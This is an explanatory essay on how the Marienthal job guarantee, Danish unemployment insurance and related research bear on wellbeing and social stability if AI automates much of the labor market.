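# What Existing Welfare States Reveal About Social Stability Under Mass Labor Automation

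## What a job provides, and how far AI has replaced work so far

Mass labor automation is a possible future in which machines do so much of the work that a large share of adults who want jobs cannot find one that pays a living wage. No country has experienced this, but living without a job is already common. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), 59.3% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job in October 2026. Another 7.1 million people were unemployed, meaning they had no job and were looking for one, and 105 million were outside the labor force, mostly because they were retired, studying, ill or caring for someone.

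Governments support many of these people, and some of the programs are large and old enough to learn from. Danes who lose their jobs draw unemployment insurance. Austria and France paid older workers to retire early. Gulf monarchies give citizens government jobs, and Israel pays stipends to ultra-Orthodox men who study religious texts instead of working. These cases offer evidence on how people fare without paid work and whether everyone else keeps accepting the arrangement and paying for it.

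*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, compares the unemployed with retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. Debates about AI and work tend to skip this evidence, according to the paper. Losing a job usually lowers life satisfaction and harms mental health, yet in large US surveys over 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. Neither group has a job, so the lack of a job can't fully explain the harm to the unemployed.

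Chan and colleagues accept that none of these groups is a direct model of an automated society. Nearly all the research comes from places where society strongly expects healthy working-age adults to hold a job. In a recent US poll they cite, 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. That expectation might weaken if jobs became scarce for everyone, and some of today's findings would then no longer apply.

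### What a job supplies

The obvious thing is pay. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who had studied mass unemployment in the Austrian village of Marienthal in the 1930s, called this the manifest function of employment. Jahoda argued that a job also has five latent functions, non-financial goods that arise as by-products:

- Time structure is an outside rhythm for the day, the week and the year. A shop assistant who opens up at nine has a reason to get out of bed at seven, and Sunday feels different from Tuesday.
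- Social contact means regular dealings with people beyond the family, such as the colleagues a bus driver chats with at the depot and would never have met otherwise.
- Collective purpose is the sense of being useful to others as part of something larger. A hospital cleaner helps to keep a ward open.
- Status is recognition from other people. Someone with a job has an easy answer when a stranger asks, "What do you do?"
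- Activity is the push to do things because somebody else has set a goal. The accountant finishes the books because they are due on Friday.

On Jahoda's account hobbies and volunteering supply some of these goods, but rarely enough of them, or regularly enough, to replace a job.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled 106 studies to test the theory. The middle column of the table below gives the gap between employed and unemployed people on each good in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium-sized difference. The right-hand column shows how strongly each good predicts mental health when the other five are held constant.

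| What the job supplies | Gap between employed and unemployed | Independent link to mental health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income (lack of financial strain) | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Unemployed people scored lower than employed people on all six goods, with the largest gap in status. Together the six goods accounted for 19% of the variation in mental health. These are correlations, and poor mental health can also lead people to lose their jobs or to see their own status as lower.

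The retirees in the same data are a puzzle for Jahoda's theory. Overall, they lacked the latent functions about as much as the unemployed did, with much less social contact and activity than people in work. But they reported almost as much status as workers (a gap of only 0.16) and much less financial strain than the unemployed. Paul and colleagues interpret the retirees' deprivation as support for the view that employment is the main source of these goods. Together with the high life satisfaction that Chan and colleagues report, it also suggests that many older people can do without a good deal of structure and company, provided they have a pension and a respectable reason for not working.

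Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the harm of unemployment comes from losing income. By 1982 Jahoda was giving income less attention than in the Marienthal research, arguing that living standards had risen since the 1930s. The psychologist David Fryer objected that this neglected poverty, as Beck, Warren and Lyonette (2024) recount in *Is any job better than no job*. The pooled results partly support Fryer, since financial strain was the strongest single predictor in the table. But the latent functions still matter, so a cash payment alone would probably replace only part of what a job provides.

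Beck and colleagues also report the criticism that the theory glorifies paid work of any kind. A worker whose shifts change from week to week gets little time structure from the job, and one whose skills go unused may get little status. Job quality therefore matters for any plan to provide jobs when the market has too few.

The third thing a job provides is political weight. States have needed their citizens' labor, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, argues that this need explains much of why governments attend to what citizens want. Its contrasting example is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Because such a state needs little tax from its citizens, its rulers are freer to ignore what citizens want.

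Workers can also strike. Frances Fox Piven, a political scientist who helped organize American welfare recipients in the 1960s, said in an interview with Gross (2020), *The Weight of Movements*, that society runs on cooperation and that people have power when they can withdraw theirs. Piven thought the jobless could still exert pressure. Welfare recipients without steady work staged sit-ins at welfare offices and organized mass claims for benefits, which clogged the system. But Piven added that protest works better when some elected officials are sympathetic. The claimants of the 1960s were also a minority in a country that still ran on human labor, so their success is weak evidence of what protest could achieve where most people have no labor to withhold.

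### How welfare states support people without work

Most support comes in one of five forms. Unemployment insurance pays time-limited benefits to people who lose their jobs and who qualify through earlier work or contributions. Means-tested aid goes only to people whose income or wealth is below a limit. Pensions support people who are past a certain age or too ill to work. Universal payments go to everyone in a population. The purest version is a basic income, a regular cash payment to individuals with no means test or work requirement. Finally, the state can create jobs itself, and under a job guarantee it promises one to anyone in a defined group who wants it.

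A benefit's replacement rate and conditionality matter as much as its form. The replacement rate is the benefit as a percentage of the earnings it replaces. Conditionality refers to the requirements, such as job search or training, that a recipient must meet to keep receiving the money.

### Stability and legitimacy

Social stability means that there is no large-scale unrest and that people continue to support the political system and its rules. Legitimacy means that both the people who pay for an arrangement and those who receive its benefits believe it is fair enough to accept. A country can be stable even if many people resent one of its benefits, and a popular benefit doesn't necessarily prevent riots about something else.

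Researchers gauge stability from counts of protests and riots, crime rates, surveys of trust in government, election turnout, and votes for anti-system parties, which reject the political order itself. To gauge a benefit's legitimacy, they can ask people whether it is fair and whether its recipients deserve it. A cruder test is whether the policy survived a recession or a change of government.

All of these measures are easy to misread. A lack of protest may come from contentment, resignation or effective policing. Low turnout is ambiguous in the same way. A policy may last because voters like it, or because a small party that benefits from it holds the balance of power. A conclusion needs support from several measures that agree.

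Wellbeing has to be measured separately, because unhappy people often stay quiet. The results also depend on which measure is used. Some of the research that Chan and colleagues review finds that unemployed people's day-to-day mood is about as good as that of people with jobs, because they have leisure in place of working hours. But they are clearly less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

### Five questions for comparing cases

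Comparing cases as different as a Danish benefit office and a Gulf ministry requires asking the same questions about each. Five questions seem likely to matter most, and Chan and colleagues collected evidence relevant to each.

1. How much of the lost income did people get back, and for how long? After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Europeans have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work, so benefits can't take all the credit. Comparisons between US states are cleaner, and there too more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk.
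2. Did people choose to stop working? Mothers at home who wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked out of financial need and would rather have been at home. Left to choose, most people seem to keep working: 85% to 89% of lottery winners did so in studies from the US and Sweden.
3. How many people around them were also out of work? In a British study unemployment hurt less when a person's partner, household or region was also short of work. This is the most hopeful finding for mass automation, but it has limits. People who still have jobs sometimes feel worse when unemployment around them is high, and the effect of job loss on death rates is larger in such places.
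4. What recognised role was open to them? Unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life on reaching retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. What changed was the name for their situation.
5. Who paid, and could they stop? After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because more of the women had given up earnings to raise children. People who live on a state benefit run a similar risk if taxpayers lose patience or the oil price falls.

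The fifth question is more about politics than psychology, and wellbeing research covers it least. A benefit can replace someone's whole income and still leave them with no way to defend that income.

### How far AI has replaced work

AI has not produced mass unemployment. The clearest change so far is in the hiring of young people, and economists still disagree about its cause.

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; revised August 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%.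 So there was perhaps a mild slowdown, but no economy-wide displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). This is the 19% gap reported in headlines, and it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

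*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) does not claim that AI caused the gap. It lists reasons to suspect AI, including that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. It also lists reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Other sources also support a cautious reading.

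Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal compare unemployment rates across occupations in *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Since 2022, the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, which looks more like a weakening job market than AI taking jobs. The three researchers think AI may be one reason recent graduates are having trouble finding work, along with higher interest rates, remote work and over-hiring during the pandemic.

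US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the rate fell only because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. People who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed, so a low rate could hide some displacement. But retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labor force, and the monthly figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

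Current data are a poor guide to AI's future effect on jobs. According to a review from Brookings, the Washington research institute, earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic statistics, and AI is improving so quickly that even a solid finding about today's models could soon be out of date. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that unemployment could reach 20%.

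Automation has not yet left a large share of any country's adults with no prospect of a job, so payroll records cannot show how a country behaves when that happens. The evidence has to come from analogous cases, in which many people stopped working because a factory closed, a state collapsed, or a government offered them money to leave their jobs.

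## Marienthal, Austria: mass unemployment in 1931 and guaranteed jobs in 2020

Marienthal lies about 25 km south of Vienna, and in the 1920s almost everyone there depended on one textile factory. The factory closed in 1929. In 1931 a team of researchers arrived to find out how unemployment had affected the village, and their work became a founding study in the psychology of joblessness. In 2020 the Austrian employment service chose the same village to try guaranteeing a job to every long-term unemployed resident.

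### Measuring life without work

The researchers worked in Marienthal from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Otto Bauer, who led Austria's Social Democrats, had suggested the village. Marcus recounts that Bauer wanted to settle an argument about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary.

*An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports that only about 80 of the 1,500 inhabitants still had work. The research team didn't want to offend people in distress, so none of its ten psychologists came only to observe. They asked each household what it needed most, handed out clothes from Vienna, and ran sewing and gymnastics classes. They also used some deception. If they suspected that a mother was making the family's meals sound worse than they were, they had the doctor scold her for mistreating her children, then compared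 her defense of her housekeeping with her earlier account.

The results appeared in 1933 in a short book by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, *Marienthal*. Much of its evidence came from simple measurements:

- Time sheets. Residents wrote down how they spent the day. One unemployed man's sheet contains the line "In the meantime, midday comes around."
- Walking speed. Someone noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so the team hid with a stopwatch and checked. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that the women were unpaid but not really unemployed, because running a household still filled their day.
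- Library loans. Borrowing from the free library fell by half, although people had far more time to read.
- Club membership. People left political organizations even when these stopped charging dues. The groups that grew offered money or insurance, such as the cremation society and the cycling club.
- Christmas lists. Children in Marienthal asked for presents worth 1.50 schillings on average, against 4 schillings for children from nearby villages with less unemployment.

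Men also lost track of time. Oeser reports that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and that people came late even to meals. This finding is the basis for Jahoda's later claim that a job structures people's time. Most people did less with their free time than they had done in the evenings after a factory shift when they were employed.

### Shrinking benefits and four attitudes

Three-quarters of families lived on unemployment payments, which fell in stages. Unemployment relief was followed by a lower "emergency help" of 0.72 to 1.85 schillings a day (10 to 20 US cents at the time), as McMurry describes. After that a person was *ausgesteuert*, or ineligible for further payments. People on relief lost it if they took another job, so they could safely add to it only by growing vegetables and breeding hares.

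The average income was about one schilling a day. Half of all suppers were coffee and a little bread. Children took decent lunches to school just after the benefit arrived and went hungry in the days before the next payment.

Jahoda and colleagues closely studied about a hundred families and sorted them by attitude. The table combines the shares from Young with the incomes from Lazarsfeld and the book. Income is per "consumer unit", which adjusts for household size.

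| Attitude | Share of families | Monthly income (schillings) | Typical behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbroken | 16% | 34 | Still made plans and tried to improve their position |
| Resigned | 48% | 30 | Kept an orderly home but had cut their wants to fit their income |
| In despair | 11% | 25 | Cared for home and children but had lost hope |
| Apathetic | 25% | 19 | Had stopped planning and let the household go |

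Attitudes got worse as income fell, and only about 15 schillings a month separated a family that still made plans from one that had given up. The rules blocked most casual earnings, so many of the income gaps probably came from which stage of benefits a family had reached and whether any member still had a job. But the table can't prove that poverty caused the despair. A family that was coping well may also have grown more vegetables, and people who had once been especially well off reacted differently from the rest.

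These shares are uncertain. Oeser gives much milder figures for all families in the village: 23% unbroken, 69% resigned and 8% broken. The closely studied families were probably needier than average.

Lazarsfeld considered resignation a temporary phase. Families could lower their wants only so far, and benefits were going to keep falling, so the team expected many of the resigned to break down. Data on children's health supported this expectation. In the families of the healthiest children, 38% of members still had work, while no one in the families of the frailest did.

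### Why there was no revolt

Many Marxists of the time expected mass unemployment to bring revolution, as the sociologist Christian Fleck notes in an introduction to the book by Jahoda and colleagues. Marienthal seemed a likely place for one because the village had been a stronghold of the labor movement, with well-attended meetings and a strike in the early 1920s.

Lazarsfeld's explanation is that people wanted less as they received less, so they did not feel the full pressure of their situation. People whose wants shrink this way feel little anger. The decline of the clubs also made protest harder, because protest needs people who meet, read the same news and trust each other, and Marienthal was losing all of that. Conflict continued between neighbors, who denounced one another to the authorities more often each year. Workers could no longer use strikes to apply pressure because the factory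 had already closed.

The benefits may also have kept people quiet. Resigned families depended entirely on the existing relief laws, which gave them a reason to fear any disruption. The study did not compare villages with and without relief, so this explanation is a guess.

The apathy seen in Marienthal also appeared elsewhere. In 1938 Lazarsfeld co-wrote a review of over 100 studies from the Depression. According to Kasy and Lehner's *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), the review's general conclusion was that unemployment led to apathy and a loss of purpose and confidence, not to political radicalization.

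That finding is about unemployed people, and a quiet unemployed population is poor evidence of a stable country. By late 1933 an authoritarian regime under Engelbert Dollfuss governed Austria. In Germany, where the government had also cut benefits and public spending during the slump, the Nazis became the largest party in parliament in 1932. The slump, the cuts and the votes came too close together for their order to show what caused what. But people with jobs, savings or businesses to lose also vote and march, and they may be more active than those who have already lost everything.

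The United States responded to the Depression partly with public jobs, such as environmental work for young men in the Civilian Conservation Corps. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that participation lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%, although it had no short-run effect on wages or on whether they worked. These results don't show how public jobs affected American politics.

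Jahoda returned to Marienthal late in 1933 and came to a similar view about work. The Dollfuss regime was pushing the unemployed into a labor scheme that it called voluntary. Fleck writes that Jahoda opposed almost everything about the regime but supported the scheme, arguing that only work of some kind could counter the resignation.

### Poverty or lost routine?

David Fryer, the psychologist who objected that Jahoda had neglected poverty, explained this misery differently. As Chan and colleagues describe his view, unemployment harms people mainly through lost income. Severe money worries leave them unable to plan or to act on their plans, and this loss of control damages their mental health. Fryer's account implies that a full replacement income would solve most of the problem, whereas Jahoda's implies that an unemployed person would still lack structure, status and purpose.

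Marienthal can't show whether the loss of work itself did the harm, as Jahoda argued, or the loss of income, as Fryer did, because people lost their jobs and most of their income together. Their attitudes were linked to their income, which supports Fryer. But they also stopped borrowing free library books, left free newspapers unread, and quit political parties that had waived their dues, which supports Jahoda. Fryer could reply that people who don't know how they will feed their children have little patience for reading.

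The psychologists Creed and Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing, as Fryer would expect. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, as Jahoda would expect, but social contact and regular activity did not. Paul, Scholl and colleagues later found much the same ranking in their pooled analysis. Both studies show only correlations.

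The weak result for social contact fits other research that Chan and colleagues review. Unemployed Europeans don't necessarily see less of friends and family, but they do leave clubs and give up expensive outings, mainly because they are short of money. So a decent unemployment benefit might have kept some of Marienthal's clubs going, though probably not the ones that people left even though membership was free.

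### The job guarantee

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 until the spring of 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria promised a job there to every resident who had been unemployed for a year or more, or who was nearing a year after nine months without work.

Participants first spent about eight weeks in training and counseling, which was compulsory for people on benefits. They could then refuse a job and stay on unemployment benefits without a penalty, but everyone who got an offer accepted it.

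By July 2022, 112 people had qualified and 80 of them had found work. Forty-five worked for a new social enterprise, 22 had subsidized jobs with ordinary employers and 13 had unsubsidized jobs. The social enterprise did carpentry, renovation, gardening and childcare, and it adapted the work to people's health and family duties. Full-time pay started at the minimum in the relevant collective agreement, about 1,500 euros a month, compared with an average wage of 3,308 euros in the municipality.

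Werner V., a 60-year-old participant with several degrees, had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. In the program, he documented Marienthal's history for the local museum. Kasy and Lehner's 2022 version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* includes participants' own accounts. They are warm, but accounts chosen for a report are likely to be positive.

Kasy and Lehner helped design the program and also evaluated it, but they publicly registered their main methods before it began. They made three comparisons.

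- Early starters against late starters. The researchers paired up the first 62 participants by age, sex, education, health, benefit level and past unemployment, then picked one of each pair at random to start four months earlier. In February 2021 the first group was in the jobs phase and the second was still waiting, so a survey could compare them.
- The town against a "synthetic" town. This is a weighted average of similar towns in Lower Austria, with weights chosen so that its unemployment had followed the same path as Gramatneusiedl's over the previous ten years. It shows whether the guarantee affected other residents, for example by displacing ordinary jobs.
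- Participants against similar people elsewhere. The researchers surveyed 71 long-term unemployed people in three of those towns. Unlike the late starters, these people had no guaranteed job to look forward to, and the researchers could follow them for longer.

The randomized comparison gives the cleanest evidence. All outcomes in the table below except income are on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column gives the probability of an improvement at least this large if the program had no effect.

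| Outcome in February 2021 | Early starters | Late starters | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | below 0.001 |
| Economic security | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Benefits of work (Jahoda's five plus income) | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Social inclusion | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Physical health | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Freedom from depression symptoms | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
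| Preferences (risk, patience, trust and others) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Early starters had been employed for only about half their days by then, compared with 6% for late starters. If the whole effect came through employment, the effect of having a job would be roughly twice the gaps in the table.

Kasy and Lehner expected no change in physical health or preferences over a few months and included questions about them as a check. If participants had been giving cheerful answers just to please the researchers, those scores would probably have risen too.

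The social inclusion result comes from the number of new people participants had met. Early starters had met about nine in the past month and late starters about four. The program made no difference to the measure's other part, whether people had a partner.

The results on status are harder to interpret. The randomized comparison showed no effect on the general status scale, on which people rate their standing now, compared with the past, and in the future. But a narrower measure of feeling recognized by others, part of the benefits-of-work scale, rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Both early and late starters also rated their status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. Kasy and Lehner suggest that the promise of a job had already raised the late starters' status, which would hide the effect in the randomized comparison. That is plausible, but only about a third of the people contacted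 in the other towns answered the survey, compared with roughly three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Kasy and Lehner present the results as a confirmation of Jahoda, but the early starters also had 44% higher income. Reduced financial strain accounts for nearly a third of the improvement on the benefits-of-work scale, and the gains in time structure, purpose and social contact were each too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is strong evidence that a decently paid, voluntary job helps people who have been unemployed for years. It would have needed a third group, given the extra 392 euros but no job, to separate Jahoda's explanation from Fryer's.

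### Effects on the town, and the cost

Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1% of working-age people, a larger drop than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, from 5% to 4% in 2021. This result is less conclusive because roughly three in ten comparison towns did as well or better. The 2022 version of the paper reported a slight rise in short-term unemployment relative to the synthetic town, but with data covering a longer period, Kasy and Lehner find no systematic increase.

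The newly unemployed in Gramatneusiedl found jobs faster than those in the synthetic town, contrary to the common objection that people will stop looking for work if the state promises them a job after nine months. Over the whole program, eligible people spent 555 more days in work than their counterparts elsewhere, partly because they also held more unsubsidized jobs.

The job guarantee increased spending. Lehner (2025), in *Ist die Jobgarantie die richtige Antwort auf Langzeitarbeitslosigkeit?* ("Is the job guarantee the right answer to long-term unemployment?"), reports that monthly spending per long-term unemployed person rose by 28%, from 1,397 to 1,785 euros. The extra 388 euros almost exactly matched the 390-euro rise in participants' incomes. INET Oxford's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2023) wrongly concluded that the guarantee was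 free, after comparing the employment service's forecast of 29,841 euros per participant per year with about 30,000 euros for a year of unemployment benefits. Kasy and Lehner add that net costs were lower after the first 18 months, as more people moved into unsubsidized work.

Lehner estimates that a guarantee for all 74,000 long-term unemployed people in Austria would cost an extra 345 million euros a year, or 0.07% of GDP. This assumes that the extra cost per person would stay the same and that officials could find suitable work for tens of thousands of people as they did for 80.

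The sample is the main weakness. Only 43 people answered most of the survey questions behind the table, and 38 reported their income. All of them lived in one small municipality, during a pandemic, with social workers on hand and television crews visiting. The program also employed only 1% to 2% of the local workforce, while most of the participants' neighbors had ordinary jobs. In 1931 almost the whole village was out of work. Nobody has tested a job guarantee under those conditions, which matter most for mass automation.

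### What Austria did afterwards

The program ended in March 2024 despite good results and a modest extra cost. The public employment service, which financed the jobs, had budgeted for them only until then. Plans to extend the program across Lower Austria failed after the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) joined the state government, Lehner writes, and the participants still in the program lost their jobs. About a hundred people in one village had little power to prevent this.

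The European Commission set aside 23 million euros for job guarantee pilots from 2025, partly because of the Marienthal results. Lehner surveyed unemployed people and found strong support for both a job guarantee and a basic income, with a clear preference for the guarantee.

Vienna.at's *Long-term Unemployment* reports that Austria's finance minister, the Social Democrat Markus Marterbauer, later visited Gramatneusiedl and praised the finished project. The federal government plans to support jobs in nonprofit enterprises in 2026 and 2027 through a program called 55+.

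## Denmark: generous unemployment insurance with a duty to look for work

In Marienthal, people lost their routine and most of their income at the same time, so nobody could tell which loss did the harm. The two are easier to separate in Denmark, where people who lose a job can draw insurance benefits for two years, hospital care is free, and national registers record who worked where and who later died. The damage from losing a job is still large there, which suggests that lost income is not the whole problem.

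### From dismissal to the last payment

Danes call their system flexicurity, from "flexibility" and "security". Employers can dismiss people fairly easily, and in return workers get good benefits and help finding their next job. *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025), a reform agreement published by the employment ministry, describes the Danish labor market as one of the most flexible in the world.

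The insurance is voluntary. In an answer to the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, a ministry contrasts it with cash assistance, a means-tested benefit that forms the bottom layer of the safety net. The steps below for an insured worker use the 2026 rates from Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Vejledning om satser mv. på arbejdsløshedsforsikringens område 2026* (2025) and the rules in a-kasser.dk's *Unemployment benefits*.

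1. Joining. The worker joins an *a-kasse*, or unemployment insurance fund. Many funds grew out of trade unions and still work closely with them, but all of them pay the same benefits. The insurance contribution is 407 kroner a month (about 55 euros), and each fund adds its own fee. Members can claim after a year if they have earned at least 286,632 kroner.
2. Dismissal. The employer pays for the first days without work, at 1,017 kroner a day. Then the fund takes over.
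3. The amount. The benefit is 90% of earlier pay, up to a cap of 22,041 kroner a month (about 2,950 euros). Members with a long record can get up to 26,198 kroner for the first three months.
4. The time limit. Benefits last for two years within a three-year period. Every hour of work adds two hours of benefit, up to one extra year, so six months of work can buy another twelve months of support. The basic limit was four years until a 2010 reform halved it.
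5. Afterwards. Someone who still has no job can apply for cash assistance, but savings or a partner's income may rule it out.

The 90% rate applies to pay after an 8% payroll contribution is deducted, so the benefit is only about 83% of gross pay. Workers also reach the cap at a fairly low wage, which 3F's *Dagpengesatser pr. 1/1-2026* (2025), a rate sheet from a large trade union, puts at 26,620 kroner a month.

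A machine operator who earned 35,000 kroner a month gets 26,198 kroner a month, or 75% of the old wage, for the first three months after dismissal. The payment then drops to 22,041 kroner, or 63%, for the remaining 21 months. This assumes the operator had paid into an unemployment insurance fund for at least four years and had worked full time for at least two of the last three years. The table compares this worker with two others who have the same record. It uses 2026 rates before tax and assumes that none of them finds any work.

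| Monthly pay before dismissal | Months 1–3 | Months 4–24 | Total over two years | Share of lost pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26,620 kr. | 22,041 kr. | 22,041 kr. | 528,984 kr. | 83% |
| 35,000 kr. | 26,198 kr. | 22,041 kr. | 541,455 kr. | 64% |
| 50,000 kr. | 26,198 kr. | 22,041 kr. | 541,455 kr. | 45% |

Denmark's unemployment insurance protects low earners well but leaves an engineer or programmer with less than half of their former pay. This matters because AI may displace more well-paid office workers than factory closures did.

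New graduates can claim benefits from the day after graduation if they joined a fund at least a year earlier, as students. A graduate without dependents gets 15,759 kroner a month, which falls to 10,838 kroner after about three months if the graduate is under 30. Few countries' unemployment insurance covers people who have never had a regular job, and the hiring of young people is where AI seems most likely to have had an effect so far.

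### The duty to look for work

Recipients must register as unemployed, look for work and be available to start. Under the 2025 reform, they must attend at least four interviews in their first six months and accept at least one "activation" offer, such as training or a work placement. Caseworkers can exempt the quarter of people close to the labor market who need the least help.

The rules also penalize people who do little or no paid work. Every four months the fund counts a member's working hours, and anyone with 148 or fewer loses one day's benefit. Hours in subsidized jobs and work placements don't count. The operator in the example would lose about 1,000 kroner each time, which is a small penalty. People who have drawn benefits for about four of the past eight years have their benefit period shortened by a month.

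Volunteering can reduce the benefit in some circumstances, according to a-kasser.dk, although funds now accept it more often. The reasoning is that a volunteer may not be free to take a job. This makes sense while employers are hiring, but it works against Jahoda's advice about time structure and purpose, and where jobs are scarce it would discourage one of the better substitutes for work.

The duty to look for work has the same weakness, because it assumes there are jobs to find. The 2025 agreement is based on the expectation that everyone can take a job within six months, and it registers all new applicants for cash assistance as ready for work. Four interviews can help a dismissed machine operator find a job at another factory, but they can't do much if the other factories have automated too.

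### Job loss and death rates

Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, used registers covering everyone in Denmark from 1980 to 2006 to study private firms with a single workplace that closed between 1986 and 2002. Plants usually close for business reasons, so studying closures avoids the problem that sick people are more likely to lose their jobs.

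Browning and Heinesen followed 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 who had worked full time at these plants and had a steady employment record. The comparison group came from about 630,000 observations of similar men at workplaces that were not closing or shrinking. They used 56 characteristics, including age, education, past earnings, industry and earlier hospital stays, to estimate each man's chance of being at a plant about to close. They gave more weight to the men in the comparison group who most resembled those at the closing plants, which made the average characteristics of the two groups almost identical.

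In the year of the closure, the displaced men's risk of death was 84% higher, with a wide margin of error from 44% to 134%. Few working-age men die in any one year, so this meant 120 deaths where about 65 would have been expected. The risk was 36% higher over the first four years and 10% higher over twenty years, which came to roughly one extra death for every 100 men over the full twenty years. The gap did not disappear after a few years, as it would have if job loss had only hastened deaths that were about to happen anyway.

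Circulatory diseases, including heart disease and strokes, caused about three-fifths of the extra deaths in the first year. There were 15 suicides compared with an expected 4, a large relative increase but one based on very few cases. Hospital admissions that year rose by 70% for alcohol-related disease and by 61% for mental illness. Cancer deaths did not clearly increase, which is reassuring about the method, since stress can't plausibly cause many fatal cancers within a year.

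Admissions for circulatory disease hardly rose, even though deaths from it did. Browning and Heinesen suggest that the stress made these illnesses deadlier for men who would have been hospitalized anyway. An earlier Danish study they wrote with a colleague found no effect on admissions for stress-related illness, but it used a smaller sample and included workers with weaker ties to the labor market.

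This is strong evidence that losing a job caused deaths, though a weighted comparison can't rule out every hidden difference between the groups. It is weaker evidence about the role of money, because Danish benefits replaced only part of most men's pay, and 17% of the displaced men had not been insured three years before their last full year at the plant. The results also average men who soon found new jobs with men who never did. The study therefore shows that a generous welfare state did not prevent the harm, but it can't show how many men would have died with full wage replacement or with no benefits.

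Studies from other countries help a little with the second question. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) covers long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania, where the safety net was much thinner than in Denmark. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) covers all workplace closures in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) covers older Dutch men whose firms closed suddenly.

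| Country and group | Early increase in deaths | Later increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, men aged 20–60 | 84% in the first year, 36% over four years | 7% a year after 16–20 years |
| Pennsylvania, long-serving men | 50–100% in the following year | 10–15% a year after 20 years |
| Sweden, men | 44% over four years | None found after four years |
| Netherlands, older men | 0.60 percentage points over five years | Not covered |

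The early increases in Denmark and Pennsylvania are about the same size, despite the difference in benefits, but the later increase is smaller in Denmark. We would expect this pattern if the first shock is mostly psychological and long-run damage depends more on money, but the samples differ in too many ways to prove it. The Pennsylvanians had held their jobs longer, and many lost them in the slump of the early 1980s.

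### Where benefits do help

The earlier comparisons of depression after plant closures in America and Europe, and of suicide across US states, both suggest that benefits do help.

The transatlantic finding is only a correlation, and Americans who lose a job may also lose their health insurance. The comparison between states comes closer to showing causation, but states that pay more could also protect people in other ways, such as through better mental health care.

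Chan and colleagues conclude that how badly unemployment hurts depends largely on a society's safety net and its norm to work, meaning the expectation that healthy adults should have a job. The evidence on norms is also mostly correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign norms to countries. But it suggests why Danish benefits could cover the rent and still leave people distressed. Denmark combines generous support with a strong expectation of work, and every compulsory interview reminds unemployed people of that expectation.

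Chan and colleagues expect work norms to persist if automation takes only some people's jobs. They also report that unemployment does more harm the longer it lasts. Denmark's benefit falls after three months and stops after two years, so support falls even though the need for it is growing. The schedule is meant to get people back to work quickly, which is probably better for most Danes than a longer benefit, but the case for it weakens if there are no jobs to go back to.

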